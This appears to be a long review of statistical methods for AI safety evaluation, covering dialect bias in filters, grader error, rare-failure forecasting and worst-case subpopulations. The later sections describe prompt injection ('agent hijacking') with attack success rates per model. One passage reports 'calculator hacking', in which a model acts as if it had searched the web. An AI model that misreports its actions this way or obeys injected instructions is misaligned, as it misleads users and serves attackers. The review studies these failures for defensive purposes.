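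Every DiagSafe prompt is meant to be harmful, so these scores measure how helpfully a model handles dangerous requests but not how often it refuses harmless ones. Measuring those refusals requires separate harmless prompts, preferably worded like harmful ones.

### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators can also measure how failures are spread across prompts within a category. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each of about 45 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. He first collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting, and then 100 per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

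In the first test, 14.4% of answers failed on average, but the failures were concentrated in a minority of the pairings of a model and a prompt. 81.7% of pairings produced no failures, so the rest must have failed about 79% of the time. With only five prompts per category, one prompt that consistently produces failures can raise a category's failure rate by as much as 20 points.

Models gave unsafe answers to other prompts only occasionally. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 5% of the time, there is an 86% chance that three attempts will produce no unsafe answers, but a 99.4% chance that 100 attempts will produce at least one. Broadwater reports that failure rates under repeated sampling differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar category scores, but he gives no confidence intervals.

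He also concludes that testing each prompt only a few times systematically underestimates risk. It does underestimate the number of prompts that ever fail, but the average failure rate from three answers per prompt is correct in expectation, though noisier than with more answers.

How failures are spread across prompts matters when people or software repeat a request. A model that fails 5% of the time on every prompt has the same average failure rate as one that always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. If someone tried any one prompt ten times, the first model would have a 40% chance of giving at least one unsafe answer, while repeating the prompt would make no difference with the second.

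### From toxicity classifiers to reward models

Research on dialect began with classifiers that label social media posts as offensive. Much of it concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. According to the review in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this from human labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect.

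In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. They warned that such systems could penalise the groups that online abuse most often targets. Dialect was spuriously correlated with the labels, as identity terms are in CivilComments.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises two later studies of language models themselves. One of them, by Hofmann and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), found that models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but associated speakers of African American English with negative traits when only the dialect indicated race. The contrast was especially large in newer models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. Testing only with prompts that mention race would have missed this bias.

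Mire and colleagues, in *Rejected Dialects* (2025), tested reward models used in RLHF. The models were about 4% less accurate on average on African American English text and often scored it lower than similar text in mainstream English. This bias could teach language models to steer conversations away from the dialect. The results don't directly show that language models refuse more requests in the dialect or answer them more dangerously.

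### Filters that block too much or too little

A system may block or refuse harmless messages more often in one dialect than in others, or it may let more harmful ones through. Evaluators need to report both error rates, because a filter that flags nothing in a dialect has no false alarms but also offers no protection.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. The table shows the share of prompts that three filters flagged in Standard American English and three of the other varieties.

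| Filter and prompts | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard, harmless | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard, harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation, harmless | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

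NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in Standard American English. It also caught more of the harmful ones. LatentGuard showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The dialect seems to raise these filters' scores for both kinds of prompt, so more of each cross the fixed cut-off. A shared cut-off also affected Black patients in the chest X-ray models, but in the opposite direction.

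OpenAI's filter made almost no false alarms in any dialect, but it missed 70% of harmful prompts in Standard American English. The miss rate was only slightly higher in African American English (by 3.1 points) and Jamaican English (by 4.6 points). Some of these misses may have occurred because the benchmark and OpenAI define harm differently.

Kim and colleagues tested whether any unusual text would have the same effect by adding random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain its false alarms. But the typos accounted for 1.2 points of the OpenAI filter's 3.1-point drop on African American English.

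The images themselves showed little effect of dialect. Without safeguards, the average toxicity scores of the generated images differed by less than two points between dialects, on scales where harmful standard prompts averaged about 10 and 51. The study's main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them, so the prompts may exaggerate some features of a dialect and leave out others.

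### Retraining a filter

Kim and colleagues also trained their own filter on Standard American English only. Its average accuracy was 95.0%, but its accuracy on the worst of the 12 combinations of dialect and harmfulness was 68.2%. Nearly all of the gap between dialects came from harmless prompts that the filter flagged as harmful.

When other dialects made up 0.5% of the training prompts, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with ordinary training, 90.8% with batches that sampled each group equally, and 91.5% with group DRO. Results varied too much between runs for any method to be clearly better. When other dialects made up 1% of the prompts, worst-group accuracy exceeded 99% with all three methods.

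Real filters may need more data than this. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the filter may have learned to tell the collections apart by subject or style. A harder test would use harmful and harmless prompts about the same subjects.

### Refusals by dialect

Studies of refusals have found smaller and less consistent differences. Haq and Saldías asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. They either wrote the instruction in a dialect or had the user state an identity, such as "Black Male and a Sales Executive". Qwen never refused. The table shows how often Gemma avoided the task without citing a policy, for example by asking for the full prompt.

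| Instruction | Evasive answers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4.3% |
| African American English | 116 | 5.3% |
| Singaporean English | 16 | 0.7% |
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 | 28.6% |

Gemma evaded the task slightly more often in African American English than in Standard English, though the difference is small enough to be chance. For that dialect, the comparison doesn't support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that greatly reduces refusals. Most of the reduction came from leaving out the user's description. Singaporean English did produce fewer evasions, but the researchers used only one instruction per dialect, so the cause could be the particular wording.

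It is also unclear how many of these answers were related to safety. The test sentences were incomplete, so a model might output a request for the full prompt because it misinterpreted the task. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were explicit refusals. Whatever the cause, the high rate of such answers still meant worse service for users who said they were Black.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts containing tweets in African American English and 39% of those with tweets in Standard American English. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused. Llama's refusals usually included a statement that it should not profile or judge individuals, so many of them may have been appropriate. When the researchers presented both versions of a tweet together, Llama's refusal rate was 11% for each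 dialect.

Larger differences can appear between languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals. The prompts had the same meaning in both languages, so the difference suggests that the refusals depended on particular English words.

### Unsafe answers by dialect

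These refusal studies mostly used harmless prompts, so they don't show whether a language model gives more dangerous answers to harmful requests written in a dialect. Haq and Saldías found slightly more negative portrayals of people when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, but that finding concerns the tone of the answers, not whether someone could use them to cause harm.

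Evidence of excess harm is stronger for languages with little training data. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as prompts in well-resourced languages, even when users were not trying to bypass the safeguards. The models in that study are now old, and a gap between languages doesn't establish a similar gap between dialects.

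Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. They paired harmful messages with harmless ones that looked similar, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best and worst languages was wider for them.

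For one system, the same language had both the most false alarms and the most missed harm. Lowering the system's sensitivity would have reduced the false alarms but left that language's speakers with even less protection. The team also found that reporting only false alarms could make the language a system processed worst look the most fairly treated.

### When the grader is wrong

Differences between categories or dialects can also come from the grader. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a share r of prompts. If the grader catches a share c of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured unsafe rate is

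r × c + (1 − r) × f

A model can look safer in one harm category because the grader misses more unsafe answers there. Suppose 20% of the model's answers are unsafe in each of two categories, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers in both. If the grader catches 95% of the unsafe answers in the first category and 60% in the second, the measured unsafe rates are 20.6% and 13.6%. A grader that wrongly flags more safe answers in one dialect would instead make the model look more dangerous for that dialect's speakers.

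Graders differ substantially in how often they agree with human experts. Li and colleagues compared several graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 236 answers. Four trained safety classifiers agreed with the majority on 69.1% to 87.3% of the answers. Language models given a general instruction agreed on 80.5% to 87.3%, and the same models agreed on 89.4% to 95.3% when given a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

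*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that two of these classifiers, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, largely agreed, but that a third safety classifier, Llama-Guard, often disagreed with them. Switching a benchmark from one of the first two to Llama-Guard could therefore change the scores for the same answers.

High overall agreement with human labels can hide a grader's failures, just as high average accuracy can hide a model's. In Reynolds's *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged 54 answers on several properties, including whether they completed the task and whether they posed a risk. It agreed with Reynolds's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of the answers, depending on the property, but it did not agree on any of the answers that Reynolds marked as risky. The test had only 18 different items, and one person assigned the labels provisionally,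 so the result is best read as a warning about overall agreement rates.

Checking a grader separately for each category takes many human labels. Contreras had a person review 226 answers, on which the tool's verdicts were 93% accurate. That is about 23 answers per domain, only about eight of them unsafe. An evaluator would need about 140 human-checked answers from each of two categories to detect, with 80% power, that a grader errs on 5% of answers in one and 15% in the other.

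Dialects are harder to check because human reviewers can share the bias. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. An automated grader could closely match such annotators and still be wrong. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, also notes that researchers generally test safety classifiers by language and not by regional variety.

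## Risk estimates that average over inputs

Developers can estimate how many times a deployed system will fail by multiplying its average failure rate on a test set by the number of inputs they expect. Even if measured exactly, that rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test set. If a hidden group that the model fails on more often becomes more common after deployment, the estimate can be far too low even though the model has not changed.

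### How the average changes with the mix

In the two-group example, the system fails on 0.01% of inputs from group A and 20% of inputs from group B. If B's share of all inputs is w, the average failure rate is

0.01% + 19.99% × w

where 19.99% is the gap between the two groups' failure rates.

| B's share of inputs | Average failure rate | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 |
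| 0.1% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 10% | 2.01% | 20,100 |

The further apart the two groups' failure rates are, the more the average depends on B's share of the inputs. If the rates were equal, B's share would make no difference.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists several things that can change the mix of inputs, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal habits.

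Software engineers make the dependence explicit by defining a system's failure probability relative to an operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses this definition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reusing existing test results, but weighting each class of input by its modelled share of use instead of its share of the test cases. A tester could calculate the 0.21% this way without running another test, but only if they had identified B and knew the failure rates of both A and B.

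### What a test without failures shows

If a model has no failures on 1,000 random inputs, the rule of three puts its average failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The model could still fail on every input from a subgroup that makes up less than 0.3% of inputs, because those failures alone would not raise the average above that limit.

A test of this size contains one input from B on average, but it has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, it would produce no failures even if the system failed on every input from B.

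The 0.3% limit on the average also applies only to the tested mix of groups. If no group becomes more than k times as common, the average can grow by at most a factor of k, because no term in the weighted sum can grow by more than that. If B might become ten times as common, the test supports a limit of 3%.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a way to avoid treating a barely tested group as safe. It estimates the failure probability of each class of input as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests from that class, and multiplies this by the class's share of use. With one test from B, the estimate for B is 33%. B would add 0.033 percentage points to the estimated average if it made up 0.1% of use, or 0.33 points if it made up 1%. The 33% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, but it reflects the lack of evidence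 about B.

### Reweighting by real-world prevalence

Safety benchmarks rarely match the mix of requests that users send. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and proposed adjusting the result for each category of harm:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence

The in-the-wild prevalence is the category's share of real queries. The researchers took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The last column of the table shows the results of applying their formula to these figures.

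| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues' table gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. Their appendix lists sexual content as more frequent, so they apparently swapped the two prevalences in the table. Claude 3 Haiku was slightly more likely to refuse a sexual request than a violent one, but sexual requests were common enough to make up about 85% of the total.

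Potential harm also depends on how many people use a system. In another illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses to teenagers about suicide attempts in 12.5% of cases. They estimated that the potential harm was 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

Reweighting gives a better estimate than counting every category equally, but it relies on strong assumptions. WildChat's users may differ from those of other services, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also refuse real requests more or less often than benchmark prompts in the same category. Each refusal rate is still an average, so a failing group within a category stays hidden. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that the benchmark omits.

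### Severity

A failure rate treats all failures as equally bad, but a rare group may also be the one in which failures do the most harm, like the patients with untreated collapsed lungs. If a failure in group 1 causes an average harm of s₁, and so on, the expected harm per input is

w₁r₁s₁ + w₂r₂s₂ + … + wₖrₖsₖ

Suppose a failure causes 1 unit of harm in A and 50 units in B. B accounts for two thirds of the failures but would then account for 99% of the expected harm. The update that halved A's failure rate and raised B's from 20% to 24% slightly lowered the average failure rate, but it would raise the expected harm by 19%.

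Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used a language model to grade the severity of errors by open-weight models. The rate of catastrophic errors ranged from about 3,000 per million queries for Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Maverick to between 53,000 and 63,000 for two much smaller models. These rates are averages, so they apply only to the same mix of queries as in the test.

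Severity is hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of the harm. Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a service with about 1,000 daily users. They multiplied a failure rate of 0.6% by the share of risky requests, the chance of legal action, the number of queries and a typical award of $31,591, and got roughly $10,000. But that award is a mean on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards, and an expected cost requires the ordinary mean. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread they report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times as high.

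### Failures that share a cause

An average doesn't show whether failures arrive steadily or all at once. Suppose the system receives a million inputs a day. If B always makes up 0.1% of them and inputs fail independently, there are about 300 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 17.

Now suppose B's inputs arrive on only one day in ten, perhaps after a news event, and make up 1% of that day's inputs. The long-run average failure rate is still 0.03%, but the system fails about 100 times on an ordinary day and 2,100 times on a day when B's inputs arrive. The standard deviation of the daily failure count is about 600.

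If the failures of any two inputs on the same day have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily count is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of inputs and p is the average failure rate. In this example ρ is only 0.0012, but with a million inputs it makes the standard deviation 35 times as large.

Shared causes also weaken test results. A tester who drew every input from an ordinary day would never see B, however many inputs they drew. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so it would give too low a limit. For tests that may be correlated, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* calculates how low confidence in a limit could be, given what the tester already knows.

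A second model may not catch the first one's failures either. Suppose both models fail on 0.01% of A and 20% of B, and their failures are independent within each group. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.000009%. The true rate is 0.004%, more than 400 times as high, because both models fail often on B.

Real models often fail on the same inputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. That is about 2.5 times the share predicted from the correlations between models, although the excess did not recur across other subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

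The shared failures can also be severe. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models got the riskiest medical question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error. A doctor who consulted several models would have found that they largely agreed.

Failures cluster within tasks as well. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, grades each task with several checks. For all 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, failed checks were more concentrated in particular tasks than independent failures would be. Task difficulty explains only part of this, since the clustering remained for the top models among tasks of similar difficulty.

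When failures cluster, fewer tasks have any failure, but those tasks have more failures each. If each task has ten checks and an agent passes each check 90% of the time, 35% of tasks have no failures when the checks are independent, compared with 90% when all the checks in a task pass or fail together.

### Forecasting from a sample

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from how close each test query came to causing one. They call this a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast works as follows:

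1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.
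5. Convert that score back to a probability, which is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the top query in 100 and 1% for the top query in 1,000. The natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the forecast is 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 12.9% for the top query in 100,000.

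Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, p was the probability of one specified harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but only a proxy for how often the model gives useful instructions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

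The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. The method needs no group labels, because an unlabelled group in the sample can still supply some of the highest scores. But a group absent from the sample can't affect the fit. In the two-group example, a sample of 900 inputs has a 41% chance of containing no inputs from B. The line would then be fitted only to scores from A, although 90,000 inputs would include about 90 from B.

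Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They sampled answers from a copy of the model steered towards harmful output, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy.

They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the language model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance was 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A forecast could therefore fail if users phrase their requests differently from testers. Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts by randomly splitting one set of rewordings, so both parts had the same mix of phrasings.

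### Forecasts checked against real use

Developers can make a sample more representative by drawing it from an earlier deployment. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut them off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. A grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series, the forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's.

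The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error from the change in conversations alone would have been about 2.5 times.

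Older data gave worse forecasts. With WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

These results cover gradual changes between similar models. The sample excluded enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so failures specific to those uses could not affect the forecasts. Sample size is also a limit, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

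### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An evaluator who can't predict how the mix of inputs will change can estimate how high the average loss could become. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) measures the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. This is the conditional value at risk, computed on the expected loss for each kind of input instead of on individual losses. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the highest expected loss for any kind of input as α shrinks.

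| Minimum size (α) | B's share of the worst subpopulation | Failure rate | Limit from the average alone (p/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 20% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Each of these subpopulations contains all of B and, if there is room, inputs from A. The figure for α = 10% is also the most the average can reach if the mix of inputs changes but no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common. That figure is 0.21%, the same as the average when B grows from 0.1% to 1% of inputs.

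A developer can instead choose an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest α that meets it. For a rate of 1%, α is about 2% in this example, so the system fails on at most 1% of inputs in any subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the data.

The result depends on which attributes define the subpopulations. If the attributes identify B, the evaluator gets the failure rates in the table. If they are unrelated to B, the failure rate is 0.03% in every subpopulation and B stays hidden. If they include the whole input and its correct answer, a subpopulation can consist entirely of failures, which gives the more pessimistic limits in the last column.

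A test shows whether the system failed on each input, but not how likely it was to fail. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the chosen attributes. They average the highest predicted losses on separate data and correct for the second model's errors.

They applied this to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. In the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. They also compared four classifiers of satellite images, all with 59% to 61% accuracy on images taken up to 2013. They report that the measure identified the most robust one, which was based on CLIP. Its accuracy was 56% on images from 2016 to 2018, compared with 51% to 53% for the others, and 38% on images from Africa, compared with 31% to 33%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison of four models.

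### When an average is enough

The average is the right quantity for predicting a total. If developers know the mix of inputs and it stays stable, n inputs will produce np failures on average, even if the failures cluster. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this relationship to convert a model's failure probability into expected failures over a given number of queries. A company can't work out how many failures to prepare for from a worst-case rate of 20%, because that rate leaves out how common B is. The severity-weighted average is also the better guide for choosing between two versions of a system by total harm.

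Worst-case measures can also be too pessimistic. In the two-group example, planning for α = 0.1% means assuming that every user belongs to B. If B's share has stayed between 0.05% and 0.2% for years, an average failure rate of 0.02% to 0.05% is a more realistic forecast. Li, Namkoong and Xia, like Sagawa and colleagues, make a similar criticism of training for the worst case among all nearby distributions.

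*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) raises the further problem that a group of patients may have the worst score because their outcomes are harder to predict, even if the model does as well for them as any model could. In the study's experiments, no method for improving worst-case performance consistently did better than standard training. That result is stronger evidence against those training methods than against measuring worst-case performance.

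Past changes in the mix of inputs can help an evaluator choose α. If no kind of input has ever more than doubled its share, α = 50% may be cautious enough, which gives a failure rate of 0.05% in the two-group example. But this requires records of how common each kind of input has been, and nobody can keep such records for a group they haven't identified.

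## When users choose the inputs that fail

Past use is a poor guide to the future mix of inputs if some people are looking for failures. Someone who wants a system to misbehave will send the kind of input on which it fails most often, however rare that kind is in ordinary use. The average failure rate over ordinary use will then underestimate the actual rate.

### Adding deliberate users to the average

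Suppose a share s of requests comes from people who steer towards the worst group, which has a failure rate of r. The other requests have the ordinary mix and fail at the average rate, p. The overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × p + s × r

In the two-group example, p is 0.03% and r is group B's failure rate of 20%.

| Steered share of requests | Overall failure rate | Share of failures from steered requests |
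|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.23% | 87% |
| 10% | 2.03% | 99% |

The steered share, s, is a fraction of requests rather than of users. If 0.1% of users are looking for failures and each sends ten times as many requests as an ordinary user, s is about 1%.

Steering also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving group A's failure rate lowers the ordinary average by a sixth, but when s is 1%, it lowers the overall rate only from 0.230% to 0.225%. Halving B's failure rate instead lowers the overall rate to 0.12%. The update that halved A's rate and raised B's to 24% slightly lowered the ordinary average, but it would raise the overall rate from 0.23% to 0.27%.

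### Repeated attempts

A person who needs only one failure can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each fails with probability r, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. Ten attempts would produce at least one failure 89% of the time in group B and 0.1% of the time in group A.

The person first has to find B. Someone who drew inputs at random from the ordinary mix would need about 3,300 attempts on average to see a failure, and one failure in three would come from A. If a fraction q of the people searching find B and the rest see failures no more often than ordinary users, the effective steered share is s × q. With s at 1% and q at one half, the overall failure rate is 0.13%.

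People find a failing input faster when they use each answer to decide what to try next. Sharing can shorten the search much more, because once one person finds a failing input, everyone else can reuse it without making the 3,300 attempts.

Cost and detection, by contrast, make success less likely. Suppose the operator has a 10% chance of permanently blocking a user after each unsuccessful attempt. Someone who already knows about B still has a 71% chance of succeeding before being blocked, while someone trying ordinary inputs has a 0.3% chance. Blocking therefore protects a system best while its weak groups are hard to find, and is less effective if people can easily open new accounts.

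Attempts may not be independent either. If each input always fails or never does, repeating the same input doesn't help a user find a failure, but a user who tries ten different inputs from B will still find at least one failure 89% of the time.

Red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a system fail, provide some evidence. Many study prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attacker is often not the user but still chooses part of the agent's input.

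The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried this on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Later figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

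| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% within 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repeated attempts succeeded much more often than single ones, but less often than they would if attempts were independent. This is probably because some test scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attempt. The independence formula therefore overestimates the success of an attacker stuck with one scenario, but an attacker who can switch to an easier one may do better than the table suggests.

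### Risk analysis for intelligent attackers

Risk analysts faced a similar problem when the US government began setting priorities for protection against terrorism. Several of its methods used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. These correspond to a group's prevalence, failure rate and severity in the expected-harm sum. The wider approach, probabilistic risk assessment, began with nuclear reactor accidents, where knowing a reactor's weaknesses does not make its parts fail more often.

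Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose an attack would succeed 40% of the time on half of all days and never on the others. The average vulnerability is 20%, but an attacker who can tell the days apart will strike on a vulnerable one and succeed 40% of the time. Cox recommended two-level models instead, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

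*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which the attacker can do research before choosing between two attacks. One has a 30% chance of success and the other 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack or to 200,000 for both.

The best defence against two possible attacks depends on what the attacker may learn before choosing between them, which the defender's own probabilities leave out. In a standard analysis, the attacker will choose the attack that is more likely to work, so the defender should concentrate on that one. This is the better choice if the attacker can't learn anything useful beforehand. But an attacker who can find out whether that attack would work has a 40% chance of learning that it wouldn't, and would then try the other one.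 Against such an attacker, concentrating the defence leads to 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 if the defender splits it.

Another of their examples, which uses invented numbers, is a case of hidden stratification. A defender has records of two types of attack, X and Y, but doesn't know that some attackers are better trained than others.

| Attackers | Type X successes | Type Y successes |
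|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works better than X for both kinds of attacker. X looks four times as dangerous in the overall figures only because the elite attackers usually chose it. If the defender blocked X and all 1,100 X attacks became Y attacks, with Y's current success rate for each kind of attacker, about 919 would succeed instead of 505.

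Brown and Cox also point out that a risk estimate can change the risk. If attackers avoid the targets that analysts rank as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong, and if they follow the ranking, it becomes accurate whatever its basis. Publishing a model's failure rates by group could likewise show attackers where to start, although it also helps ordinary users in those groups protect themselves.

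### Replies from the defenders

Ezell and others argued in a 2010 paper that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of a natural disaster. Brown and Cox responded to that paper, and Ezell and Collins (2011) defended its position in *Letter to the Editor*. According to Brown and Cox's reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real assessments.

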